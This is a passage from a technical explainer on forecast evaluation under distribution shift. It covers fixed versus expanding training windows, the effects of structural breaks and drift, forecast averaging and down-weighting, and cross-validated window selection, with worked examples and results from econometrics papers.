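Clark and McCracken describe a 2006 result by Giacomini and White that covers the noise even when the series changes over time. If w stays fixed while the number of tests grows, A − D̄ shrinks towards zero, and the forecaster can calculate a confidence interval from the normal distribution in the usual way. The means and variances of the data may change, but the series must not behave like a random walk, and the dependence between distant observations must fade. The result does not cover expanding windows. It also concerns only the noise, so a narrow interval around A can still be far from the deployment error.

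A confidence interval for the average test error can be too narrow if it is calculated as though the individual errors were independent. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 independent observations and 1,000 predictors, intervals from ordinary ten-fold cross-validation were designed to miss the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. Ten-fold cross-validation uses each observation for both training and testing, so the results of different folds are correlated. Rolling windows share this problem to some extent, because neighbouring training windows overlap and the observations in one test window later become training data.

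Change can also look like noise. Schnaubelt simulated 1,000 series of 10,000 observations for each of several kinds of change, estimated the error from the first 80% of each series and compared it with the actual error on the rest. The table shows the results for a linear regression and a rolling window, with errors measured as the share of variance left unexplained:

| Process | Average miss | Typical miss (root mean square) |
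|---|---|---|
| Stationary | +0.004 | 0.019 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily | −0.018 | 0.031 |
| Coefficients jump at random | +0.002 | 0.112 |

The small positive miss for the stationary series is consistent with the difference in training length, since the tested models had 40% as much data as the final model. With random jumps, the typical miss was about six times as large as for the stationary series, but the average miss was close to zero because the jumps made the later data easier to predict about as often as they made it harder. Schnaubelt's analysis therefore classes nearly all of this error as variance. A forecaster with one series sees only one of those outcomes, and more test windows from before the jump would not have helped.

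### Scaling by a naive forecast

Dividing the error by that of a naive forecast in the same test window can remove changes that affect both forecasts equally. Suppose the naive forecast in the ten-window example has an expected MSFE of 2 in the first eight windows and 8 in the last two. The ratio is then 0.5 throughout, and the forecaster can expect it to stay there if the volatility lasts. Converting the ratio back into units of sales still requires an up-to-date estimate of the naive error, which here is 8 and gives the correct deployment error of 4.

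Scaling a model's error by the naive forecast's error can be misleading when the relation between past and future values changes. In the autoregression whose φ flips from 0.8 to −0.8, a model that uses the correct φ has an MSFE of 1 both before and after the flip. The naive forecast's MSFE rises from 1.1 to 10, so the ratio of the model's MSFE to the naive forecast's falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which wrongly suggests that the model has improved.

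The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) depends on the period used to calculate the naive errors, because it divides the model's error by the average naive error in the training data. If volatility doubles at the forecast origin, the model's error doubles at once, but the denominator changes only as new observations enter the training window. The scaled error therefore jumps even if the model's accuracy relative to the naive forecast hasn't changed.

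### Estimating one error and ranking several

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) distinguishes assessment, which estimates the error of one model, from selection, which finds the best of several. Selection only requires accurate estimates of the differences between the models' errors. Han and colleagues show that when a forecaster chooses between two models by picking the one with the lower average past error, the resulting loss of accuracy is at most the error in the estimated difference.

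In the ten-window example, suppose method A has an expected error of 1 in the earlier windows and 4 in the later ones, and method B is worse by 0.2 in every window. The averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and the errors in the next window will be 4 and 4.2. Both averages are too low by 2.4, so they are useless for setting stock levels, but they correctly rank A ahead of B. Noise also affects the choice between methods less if both tend to make large errors on the same days. If their squared errors each have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 3.2.

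However, the bias must be the same for all methods, and there is often no reason to expect this. If B instead copes better with volatile sales and has errors of 1.5 and then 2.5, its average is 1.7. The forecaster still picks A, even though A's error in the next window will be 4 and B's will be 2.5. The regression with 20 predictors fails for a similar reason, since a short training window raises the error of large models more than that of small ones. In fifty years of US earnings data, Baranovski found that the best single predictor of pay changed from sex to education in 1983, and that selection by an equally weighted average of all folds was slow to switch.

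### What has to persist

Errors from before a series changed can still be informative about later errors, because the series can change without changing the errors. Suppose sales rise by 0.1 units a day, with independent noise of variance 1, and the method forecasts tomorrow's sales as the average of the last 19 days. That average is centred ten days before the day it predicts, so the forecast is on average one unit too low at every origin. The expected MSFE is 1 + 1 + 1/19, or about 2.05, on both day 19 and day 200. The average past test error is a good estimate of future error because sales keep rising at the same rate, even though they never return to their old level.

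The average test error matches the deployed model's expected error only because the window is fixed. With an expanding window, the training average falls further behind as the series grows. Over the 181 origins from day 19 to day 199, the expected MSFE averages about 38, while the model deployed on day 200 has an expected MSFE of 102.

Assessing a method therefore requires its expected error at a given training length to persist, while selecting one requires only that the same method continues to have the lowest expected error. If volatile and calm periods alternate, the proportion of each needs to be about the same in the future as in the tests. The average of 1.6 would be right for a long deployment in which a fifth of the windows are volatile, although the next window may be volatile and have an expected error of 4.

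Two experiments by Han and colleagues show that past results can help select a model even when the process changes. They scored current models on validation data from earlier periods, which is simpler than refitting at every origin. In one experiment, the models estimated the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, which drifted slowly. Selection on the latest week alone gave an average excess error of 0.0067, compared with 0.0017 for the latest 64 weeks. For Dubai apartment prices, which changed more abruptly, selection on the latest four months gave a mean squared error of 0.069, compared with 0.095 for the whole past.

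None of this helps with a break that comes after time T and resembles nothing in the data. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that even tests that respect time order will then grossly underestimate the error, and no other way of splitting the data avoids the problem. An earlier break inside the test period gives some idea of how large the error could be. In the nested-tuning example, the forecaster's only evidence of this is the error of 82 in the first test window. The average of 41.5 describes neither an ordinary window nor one with a jump.

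## Fixed or expanding training window, and how long

If a forecaster trains a method on w observations in each test and on the latest w in deployment, w determines how much of the past the forecasts ignore. A longer window averages out more noise, but if the process has changed, the older observations bias the estimate towards values that no longer apply. An expanding window keeps the noise as low as possible but does nothing to limit this bias. A fixed window limits the bias, but its estimates don't become less noisy as more data arrive.

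Both effects are easy to calculate for a forecast equal to the mean of the last w values. Let yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where μₜ is the mean at time t and εₜ is independent noise with variance σ². If the mean never changes, the one-step forecast error combines the next noise value, with variance σ², and the error in the estimated mean, with variance σ²/w. The MSFE is therefore σ² + σ²/w, which falls with every added observation, so the longest window is best. But the gains soon become small. With σ² = 1, the MSFE is 1.05 at w = 20 and 1.01 at w = 100. Adding more data after that lowers it by less than 0.01, and a small bias is enough to cancel that gain.

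### A mean that drifts

Now let the mean follow a random walk whose steps have variance q. The latest step, between the forecast origin and the value to be predicted, comes after all w observations in the window, so all of them miss it. The step before it comes after w − 1 of them, and so on back to the oldest step, which only the oldest observation misses. The gap between the future mean and the window average is therefore a sum of steps with weights w/w, (w − 1)/w, down to 1/w. Its variance is q(1² + 2² + … + w²)/w², and the total is

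MSFE = σ² + σ²/w + q(w + 1)(2w + 1)/(6w).

The last term is close to qw/3 for long windows. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best length of about √(3σ²/q). With σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, that is 17:

| w | Noise in the estimated mean | Error from drift | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 1.22 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.338 | 1.35 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 1.672 | 2.67 |

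The steps here are only a tenth as large as the noise, so the drift would be hard to see on a plot of 17 observations. The best window length, 17, does not depend on T. An expanding window passes that length early on, and its error then grows steadily without limit.

The forecaster doesn't need to know q precisely. Any w from 10 to 30 gives an MSFE within 2% of the minimum, and a fourfold error in q changes the calculated window length by only a factor of two.

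A series that drifts steadily needs a shorter window than one that drifts randomly in steps of the same size, because steps in one direction never cancel. In the earlier example of sales that rise by 0.1 units a day, the mean of the last 19 days had an MSFE of 2.05. The best window for that series is 5 or 6 days, with an MSFE of 1.29. A method that estimates the trend could use far more data and achieve a lower MSFE.

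### A mean that jumped

Suppose instead that the mean was constant until v observations ago, when it jumped by δ. A window shorter than v contains only new data, so shortening it further just adds noise. In a longer window, a share 1 − v/w of the observations comes from before the jump and shifts the forecast by δ(1 − v/w). For w of at least v,

MSFE = σ² + σ²/w + δ²(1 − v/w)².

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derive the same expression. The MSFE is lowest when the share of old observations in the window equals σ²/(2vδ²). With σ² = 1, δ = 0.5 and v = 20, the best share is 10% and the best w is about 22. Including two observations from the old regime therefore lowers the MSFE slightly, from 1.050 to 1.048. Using all of a 100-observation series raises it to 1.17.

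If δ² is at most σ²/(2v), the formula gives a share of 100% or more, so every additional old observation helps and the forecaster should use them all. This applies to jumps of up to 0.16 at v = 20 and up to 0.5 at v = 2. The same jump can therefore justify discarding nearly all the old data after 20 observations but keeping all of it after two.

The best window length grows as new data accumulate after a jump, but a fixed window can't grow with it. Suppose the series had 80 observations before a jump of 0.5, and the fixed window is w = 22. Once 22 new observations have arrived, the fixed window's MSFE stays at 1.045. The expanding window starts out much worse, but pre-jump observations make up a shrinking share of its data, and from the 119th observation after the jump it has the lower error. An expanding window therefore eventually recovers from a single break, but it never recovers under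 continuing drift.

### When data from before a break help

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) extends this calculation to regression models. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that the best share of pre-break data is larger when the break in the coefficients is small, the noise variance rose at the break, and few observations have arrived since. If the noise variance is the same before and after the break, the best share has the same form as above, multiplied by a factor that is likely to grow with the number of predictors. This fits the earlier regression example, where a short training window hurt the larger model more.

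In the example with δ = 0.5 and v = 20, the best share of old data rises from 10% to 15% if the noise variance was 0.25 before the jump and 1 after it. If the variance was 2 or more before the jump, the best share is zero, because the old observations are too noisy to justify the bias they add.

To use these results, a forecaster would need to know when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated forecasting with and without that knowledge. In their series, a variable depends on its own previous value (coefficient 0.9) and the previous value of a predictor (coefficient 1). The table covers series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. It shows each method's MSFE divided by that of a model fitted on all the data, so values below 1 are improvements. The last column gives the results of averaging the forecasts from all possible window lengths of at least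 ten observations.

| What changes | Post-break data, date known | Post-break data, date estimated | Average over window lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.017 | 1.030 |
| Own coefficient falls to 0.7 | 0.568 | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises to 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.791 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises to 2 | 0.369 | 0.400 | 0.563 |
| Noise standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 | 1.174 | 1.207 | 1.038 |
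| Noise standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1.136 | 1.008 | 1.017 |

When a coefficient changes, training on the 25 most recent observations gives more accurate forecasts than training on all 100, often by a wide margin. Having to estimate the date of the change reduces accuracy only slightly if the change is large. It reduces accuracy more for the smaller change in the predictor's coefficient, where averaging, which needs no date, gives better results.

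Pesaran and Timmermann also used estimates of the break to calculate the best number of pre-break observations to keep. This usually did slightly worse than discarding all the old data, even when the break date was known. When the own coefficient fell to 0.7, for example, the relative MSFE was 0.592, compared with 0.568 when the old data were discarded. Keeping a few old observations can help so little that errors in estimating the size of the break easily outweigh the gain.

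Discarding all the data from before a break improves the forecast only if the break is large enough. In the jump example with T = 100 and v = 20, the forecast from the last 20 observations and the forecast from all 100 are equally accurate at δ = 0.25, which is one standard error of the difference between the pre-break and post-break averages. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, show that one standard error is the general threshold when the break date is known. If the forecaster must estimate the date, the threshold can rise to three standard errors, or δ = 0.75 in the example.

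Standard break tests check whether there was any break at all. With a known break date and a 5% significance level, they detect one when the measured jump exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Boot and Pick instead test whether the break is large enough to matter for forecasting, which raises the threshold to 2.65 standard errors. In a large collection of US macroeconomic series, their test found breaks two to three times less often than a standard test did. Responding only to those breaks gave a substantially lower average MSFE than responding to every break the standard test found.

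The effect of old data is less predictable in autoregressions. Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, found that old data can sometimes reduce bias as well as noise. Estimates from short samples tend to understate a series' persistence. If the true φ is 0.7, an estimate from 20 observations averages about 0.55. If φ fell from 0.9 to 0.7 at the break, including some pre-break data will raise the estimate towards 0.7. If φ had risen instead, old data would lower the estimate further, so the best window depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

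Forecast error can rise and then fall as the window reaches further back past a break. Nocciola, in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated pairs of series that move together in the long run. In one case, the link between them weakened ten observations before the forecast. Adding five pre-break observations gave the worst forecasts, but adding 20 or more gave better forecasts than adding none, and the longest window was best. When the same change was 100 observations old, the best window included only three observations from before it. After the recent break, a forecaster who tried adding only a few pre-break observations would have wrongly concluded that older data make forecasts worse.

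### Flexible models need longer windows

The window length w should also depend on the model, as the drift formula shows. If a regression estimates ten coefficients instead of one, the noise term is roughly ten times as large, so with the same total drift the best window is between three and four times as long. Pesaran and Timmermann advise using at least two or three observations per coefficient, however the series behaves.

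In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to any kind of model. They prove a three-term upper bound on the forecast error: the error of the best model of that kind, the noise from fitting it on limited data, and the largest difference between the present distribution and any past one in the window. A more flexible model reduces the first term but increases the second, so it needs a longer window, which can increase the third.

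In the worked case, the relation between predictor and outcome moves by η each period. The bound is lowest at a window length proportional to η^(−1/2) for a linear model and η^(−3/5) for a flexible one. For η = 0.0001, ignoring constants, these windows are 100 and about 250 observations long. With enough drift, the linear model is better even if the true relation is curved, because there is too little relevant data to fit the flexible model.

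Capponi and colleagues also compared models on the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. During the three recessions in that period, a linear model fitted on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted on the whole history in more than half of the industries. Because the model and the window both differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window. When both windows were used with a random forest, the 64-month version beat the full-history version in at least half of the industries in several years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003. These were not recession years, so a forecaster who shortened the window only in recessions would have missed them.

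The amount of data and its age are separate choices. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, refitted a neural network every month to predict the returns of up to 1,000 US shares over the next few minutes or hours. One version trained on six consecutive months, and another on six months drawn at random from the preceding twelve, with recent months more likely to be drawn. Both also included the two latest months in the final fit. For five-minute returns, the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.0135 with consecutive months and 0.0190 with the random draw. Longer histories of 12 or 24 months did not consistently improve accuracy, and the best choice varied with the forecast horizon.

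This is weak evidence for any particular window, since Chalvatzis used one random draw per model and identified the best versions after seeing the test results. Accuracy also changed far more over time than between versions. For an average of all the models, the five-minute correlation fell from 0.0372 in the first half of 2025 to 0.0028 in the second.

### The case for an expanding window

If the relationships are stable, a fixed window throws away useful data, though how much this matters depends on the window's length. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compares windows of 125 to 1,000 observations for predicting the volatility of a financial series. From 250 observations onwards, the errors hardly change and almost match those of an expanding window. For monthly inflation, however, windows of 120 to 240 months did better than shorter or longer ones.

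For short series, the expanding window recommended earlier adds little error even if the mean drifts. In the drifting series above, with σ² = 1 and q = 0.01, the best window is 17 observations, which gives an MSFE of 1.12. Using 40 observations raises it only to 1.16. A more complicated model may need all 40 just to estimate its coefficients.

Keeping old data also helps when only the variance has changed, as the last two rows of the simulation table show. This holds even if the old data were much noisier, but adding only some of them can make the estimate of the mean worse. Suppose the mean never changed, but the noise variance fell from 4 to 1 at the start of the last 20 observations. The average of those 20 has a variance of 0.05. Extending the window to 40 raises this to 0.063. At 60 it is back to 0.05, and at 100 it is down to 0.034. For prediction intervals, Pesaran and Timmermann point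 out that the forecaster should estimate the mean from the full sample but the forecast error variance from the period after the break.

A medium-length window can be the worst choice when a process returns to an earlier state. Suppose the mean was 0 for 60 observations, then 1 for 30, and has been back at 0 for the last 10. With σ² = 1, forecasting with the mean of the last 10 observations or the mean of all 100 gives an MSFE of 1.10. A window of 40 gives an MSFE of 1.59 because three quarters of its data come from the middle period.

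When regimes recur, a long record helps only if the model can use it to estimate the level of each regime and the odds of switching. In the earlier example, demand sits near 10 or 20 units, with a 5% chance each month of switching. With added noise of variance 1, a forecast equal to the long-run mean of 15 is always about 5 units off and has an MSFE of 26, while repeating last month's demand gives 7. If demand is now at 10, a model that includes both levels and the switching odds predicts 13.6 for twelve months ahead, with an MSFE of about 24. A model fitted on a single year at 10 would predict 10 and have an MSFE of about 37.

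### Averaging and down-weighting

A fixed window gives full weight to its oldest observation and no weight to the one before it. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that this makes the estimates jump whenever an influential observation enters or leaves. With w = 17, an outlier of 10 units raises the forecast by 0.59 for 17 periods, and then the effect disappears all at once.

One alternative is to fit the same model on several window lengths and average the forecasts. Another is exponential down-weighting, which gives each observation γ times the weight of the one after it, with γ slightly below 1. The table compares them for a series of 100 observations with σ² = 1 and a jump 20 observations before the end.

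| Forecast | MSFE, no jump | Jump of 0.25 | Jump of 0.5 | Jump of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 20 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Mean of all 100 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.65 |
| Average of these two forecasts | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Average over all windows from 10 to 100 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Down-weighting, γ = 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Down-weighting, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.52 |

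At a jump of 0.25, where the short and long windows tie at 1.05, the average of the two forecasts is better than either. The short-window forecast is unbiased but noisy, and the long-window forecast is biased but less noisy, so averaging them halves the bias and removes much of the noise. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, derive the best weights for combining an expanding and a rolling window. They report that the combination often improves accuracy in simulations and on real data.

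The short window has an advantage in the first row of the table because its length happens to match the date of the jump. A window of 10 would give an MSFE of 1.10 in every column, while a window of 40 would do about as well as the average over all windows. Averaging thus protects against a bad choice of w but does not necessarily beat a reasonable one.

Results on real data are similar. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 share-index futures up to November 2008. Averaging forecasts over windows gave a root-mean-square error 3.2% below that of a model fitted only on data since the last detected break, and the difference was statistically significant for 40% of the series. But a single 85-week window did equally well on average, and an expanding window was only 0.2 percentage points behind. Most of the gain therefore came from not relying on detected breaks, and very little from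 averaging.

Averaging did better on monthly inflation in 21 countries. *Forecasting Random Walks Under Drift Instability* (Pesaran and Pick, 2008) compared averaging and down-weighting with a single eight-year window. The two alternatives had lower errors in 86% of the comparisons and significantly lower errors in 43%, and the single window was never significantly better. For Iceland, averaging cut the root-mean-square error by 20%, and down-weighting with γ = 0.95 cut it by 24%. The result for down-weighting suggests that eight years was too long for that series and that a shorter window might have achieved much of the same gain. In Chalvatzis's experiment, an average of all twelve models beat every individual model at horizons of 15, 20 and 25 minutes but not at the other five horizons.

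Down-weighting requires choosing γ instead of w, and the results are just as sensitive to that choice. In a long series, the noise in the estimated mean is σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), the same as for a window of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) observations, which is 39 for γ = 0.95 and 199 for γ = 0.99. This noise does not shrink as data accumulate, as it does with an expanding window. For the drifting mean with q = 0.01, the best γ is about 0.905. Its MSFE of 1.105 is the lowest that any weighting of past observations can achieve, but the best fixed window's is only slightly higher, at 1.121.

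Down-weighting also works inside a rolling-window test if the window is long enough to include nearly all the weight. With γ = 0.95, the latest 90 observations carry 99% of the weight, so with w = 90, γ controls how quickly older data lose influence. If w were 20, the window would cut off 36% of the weight and the test would evaluate a different method. The forecaster rarely knows q, δ or v and has to choose w or γ from the data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), for example, looks for the longest recent window in which any change is still negligible.

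## Choosing the training length from the data

The forecaster can choose the training length w by trying several values on past data and keeping the one with the lowest error, instead of first estimating the size and timing of past changes. This selection method works for any model and any kind of change, but its error estimates are noisy, so it often selects the wrong length.

### Scoring each start date

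Pesaran and Timmermann search over start dates for the training data instead of lengths. In their simulations with T = 100, the method works like this:

1. Reserve the last 25 observations, 76 to 100, for testing.
2. Pick a start date m, fit the model on observations m to 75, forecast observation 76 and record the squared error.
3. Add observation 76 to the training data, refit, forecast observation 77, and continue to observation 100. The average of the 25 squared errors is the score for m.
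4. Repeat for every start date from 1 to 65. Later dates would leave too little training data for the first test.
5. Take the start date with the lowest score, fit the model on everything from that date to observation 100, and forecast observation 101.

The start date m stays fixed while the origin moves, so each candidate is an expanding window that ignores the data before m. This suits a series with a break, because a good start date remains good as new data arrive. For a drifting series, a window of fixed length w whose start moves forward with the origin makes more sense.

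The table compares this method with two alternatives, using the same kind of simulated series as before. Each figure is an MSFE divided by the MSFE of a model fitted on all 100 observations.

| What changes | Break after observation | Cross-validated start date | Data since estimated break | Average over window lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.032 | 1.017 | 1.030 |
| Own coefficient falls to 0.7 | 25 | 0.739 | 0.740 | 0.736 |
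| Own coefficient falls to 0.7 | 50 | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.666 |
| Own coefficient falls to 0.7 | 75 | 0.815 | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises to 1.5 | 50 | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises to 2 | 50 | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.546 |
| Predictor's coefficient rises to 2 | 75 | 0.559 | 0.400 | 0.563 |

For breaks in the middle of the series or earlier, cross-validation does about as well as estimating the break date. It does much worse when the own coefficient falls after observation 75. The latest start date it can choose is observation 65, so its training data always include at least 11 observations from before the break. On average it used 55 observations, although only 25 came from after the break. Giving the method the true break date left its score unchanged at 0.815, because it couldn't choose a date that late. Doubling the series to 200 observations didn't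 solve the problem either, since the reserved stretch doubled too.

The simple average in the last column includes windows as short as ten observations, some of which contain only new data. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried weighting each forecast by the inverse of its MSFE in the reserved stretch. This weighting limits the average to start dates that cross-validation can score. For the same late break, the weighted average gave 0.884, compared with 0.732 for equal weights.

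Reserving more observations for testing makes the scores less noisy, but it rules out some later start dates and gives more influence to old results. When only the noise variance changed, so that the whole series was the best training set, cross-validation raised the MSFE by about 3%.

Like any other tuning, the search for w should use only the data in each outer training window. Searching over lengths can also produce spurious evidence of predictive ability. To address this, *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) proposes tests that cover many lengths at once.

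### Scoring every length on the same origins

Reserving one stretch of the series for testing ensures that every candidate training length is tested on the same observations. In an ordinary rolling-window test, the observations can differ because shorter training windows allow earlier forecast origins. With the shop's 1,000 days of sales and a horizon and stride of 28 days, a training length of w = 90 days gives 32 test windows, while w = 365 gives 22.

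Suppose a series of 100 observations has a constant mean, but its noise variance rises from 1 to 4 halfway through. The forecaster predicts one step ahead with the mean of the last w observations and compares w = 10 with w = 50. The expected MSFEs are:

| Observations tested | w = 10 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All that each length allows (11–100 and 51–100) | 2.92 | 4.05 |
| The same for both (51–100) | 4.37 | 4.05 |

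The longer window is better because the mean never changes. It looks much worse in the first row only because 40 of the shorter window's 90 tests are in the calm half of the series.

Using different test periods can obscure which length is better even if the noise variance stays at 1 throughout. The true difference in MSFE between the two lengths is then 0.08 (1.10 versus 1.02). But the average squared noise differs by chance between observations 11 to 100 and observations 51 to 100, and this difference has a standard deviation of about 0.13 if the noise is normally distributed.

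More data may not make it easier to choose the training window. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, show that when the changes in the coefficients are small, the sum of squared noise grows with the length of the series but the differences between windows do not. If the test period varies with the window, noise alone determines which window is chosen in a long series. Using the same test period for every window removes the squared noise from the comparison.

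The longest candidate therefore sets the first origin for all of them. If the shop considers w = 800, only seven test windows remain for comparing the lengths, so it may be better to leave out very long candidates.

### Changes too small to detect

Cross-validation can choose badly even when every candidate is tested on the same period. Hirano and Wright study changes so small that no test can reliably detect them, however long the series. In their setup, a jump of strength μ in a series of length T has size μσ/√T, so with σ = 1 and T = 100, a jump of 0.5 has strength 5. As the series gets longer, the jump shrinks at the same rate as the estimation error, so it is no easier to detect.

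Let r be the start of the training window as a fraction of the series, so that r = 0.5 discards the first half. Hirano and Wright measure risk as T times the amount by which the MSFE exceeds σ². For a model with one coefficient, σ² = 1 and a jump at fraction c of the series, the risk in long series approaches

R(r) = μ²((c − r)/(1 − r))² + 1/(1 − r)

for windows that start before the jump. For later starts only the second term remains. If the coefficient instead follows a random walk whose steps have standard deviation μ/T, the risk is

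R(r) = μ²(1 − r)/3 + 1/(1 − r).

Both are rescaled versions of the earlier formulas for a mean that jumps or drifts. Under random drift of strength μ, the best window covers a share √3/μ of the series, or all of it if √3/μ is above 1. That is 100% at strength 1, 35% at strength 5 and 17% at strength 10. When T = 100, a strength of 10 matches the earlier drifting mean with q = 0.01, whose best window was 17 observations.

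The start dates that cross-validation selects are widely scattered around these values. Some cluster at the two extremes, where the training window is either the whole series or the shortest allowed.

Suppose the true mean is constant over the test period, and a short window's forecasts are 0.1 above it while a long window's are 0.3 above it. The short window's expected squared error is lower by 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 per test, but the actual difference in each test is 0.08 − 0.4ε, where ε is that day's noise, with variance 1. Over 25 tests, the short window's total advantage has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so with normal noise the long window has the lower total squared error 16% of the time. With ten tests, this rises to 26%.

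How much a wrong choice raises the risk also depends on whether training starts too early or too late. For a jump of strength 10 halfway through the series, the lowest possible risk is about 2.0. Starting at r = 0.6 raises it to 2.5, while starting at r = 0.4 raises it to 4.4 because the data from before the jump add so much bias. For a jump of strength 2, the later start is worse, with a risk of 2.5 compared with 1.8 for the earlier start.

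### Averaging the start dates

Hirano and Wright propose making the choice less erratic by using the scores of all the start dates instead of only the lowest score, a method they call Laplace cross-validation. Each date gets a weight of exp(−C/2σ̂²), where C is its sum of squared errors in the reserved stretch and σ̂² is the estimated noise variance. The training window begins at the weighted average of the dates.

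Suppose the start dates 1, 41 and 81 have error sums of 26, 25 and 29, and σ̂² is 1. The weights relative to the best date are 0.61, 1 and 0.14, and the weighted average start date is 30. Ordinary cross-validation would choose 41, but a small random change in the errors could have moved its choice to 1. Only the dates are averaged, so the forecaster still fits one model on one window.

The table compares the risks of the two methods with the risks of using the best fixed start and of using the whole series. Hirano and Wright simulated the risks of the two methods, and the other risks follow from the formulas above.

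| Change | Best fixed start | Whole series | Cross-validation | Averaged start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift, strength 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Random drift, strength 5 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Random drift, strength 10 | 11.5 | 34.3 | 14.0 | 15.4 |
| Jump of strength 10, a quarter of the way through | 1.3 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Jump of strength 10, halfway through | 2.0 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
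| Jump of strength 10, three quarters of the way through | 4.0 | 57.3 | 10.3 | 16.9 |

When drift is weak, choosing a window by cross-validation gives worse forecasts than using the whole series. The loss is small in absolute terms. At T = 100, a risk of 5.3 means an MSFE of 1.053, compared with 1.013 for the whole series. Averaging removes most of this loss, but it pulls the start date towards the middle of the allowed range, which increases the error when the best start is late, as with the strongest drift and the latest jump.

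When the series jumps halfway through, estimating a single break date gives a risk of 2.9, compared with 8.0 for cross-validation. Under the strongest drift, however, estimating a break date gives a risk of 17.1, compared with 14.0 for cross-validation. Cross-validation is therefore more useful when the forecaster doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

The gains on real data were small. Hirano and Wright fitted first-order autoregressions to 210 quarterly US series. Compared with using the whole series, cross-validation raised the root-mean-square error by 1.7% on average and did worse for more than three quarters of the series. Averaging the start dates lowered the error by 0.5% on average, but still did slightly worse for more than half of the series. Averaging did better at forecasting US inflation from unemployment, beating ordinary cross-validation in seven of eight comparisons.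 For total inflation four quarters ahead, it reduced the error from 1.54 to 1.41 percentage points.

### When the coefficients change smoothly

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2017), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, treat the coefficients as smooth functions of time. They prove that the best training length is then proportional to T^(2/3). A mean that rises steadily by b in total over the series shows where this rate comes from. The average of the last w observations is too low by about bw/(2T), so the squared bias is b²w²/(4T²). Adding the noise term σ²/w and minimising the sum gives

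w = (2σ²/b²)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With b = 1 and σ² = 1, the best window is about 27 observations at T = 100 and 109 at T = 800. The series changes by the same total amount at both lengths, as if the forecaster had measured the same period eight times as often. If a longer series instead keeps rising by the same amount per observation, the best window does not grow.

The formula does not determine the window length because b is unknown. Inoue and colleagues therefore start with a test for constant coefficients, and if it finds no change, they use all the data. Otherwise, they take a preliminary window from Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation, fit the model on it with coefficients that change linearly over time, and take the coefficients' values at the end of the window. They then choose the window whose ordinary forecast is closest to the forecast from these end values. At T = 100, the candidate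 windows range from 32 to 86 observations.

In simulations with T = 200 and a linearly rising mean, choosing the window by cross-validation gave a root-mean-square error 0.590 times that of using all the data. The method of Inoue and colleagues gave 0.553, and a forecaster who knew the true mean when choosing the window could have reached 0.511. Their method improved more on cross-validation when the own coefficient dropped three quarters of the way through the sample, with a ratio of 0.685 against 0.833, even though they designed it for smooth change.

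The new method picks the window that best reproduces a trend-based forecast, so an obvious alternative is to use a trend-based forecast directly. A version of this alternative with its own rule for choosing the window did better than the new method for the rising mean, at 0.518. It did slightly worse when the own coefficient changed linearly, at 0.782 compared with 0.763.

Inoue and colleagues also forecast US output growth one quarter ahead from 1984 to 2014. In a first-order autoregression, the new method's error was 5% lower than that of a fixed 40-quarter window, and cross-validation's was 1% lower. When they added economic predictors one at a time, the new method still usually beat the fixed window, but cross-validation had a lower error than the new method for 20 of the 28 predictors. For inflation, where the coefficients appeared stable, the new method rarely improved on the fixed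 window at short horizons. The method uses one window for every coefficient, so Inoue and colleagues expect it to do worse with many predictors that change at different rates.

### Choosing the window and the model together

Choosing the window before the model can miss the best combination. In the earlier regression example, a forecaster who fixes w = 50 picks the model with two predictors, and a longer window then lowers its MSFE only from 1.36 to 1.31. The model with 20 predictors has an MSFE of 1.04 when trained on all 500 observations.

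With drift, the choice between the linear and the flexible model also depends on how curved the true relation is, which Capponi and colleagues measure by γ in their worked case. If the drift is η per period and each model is trained on its own best window, the error bounds, ignoring constants, are γ² + η^(1/2) for the linear model and η^(2/5) for the flexible one. For η = 0.0001, these are γ² + 0.010 and 0.025, so the flexible model is preferable only if γ is above about 0.12.

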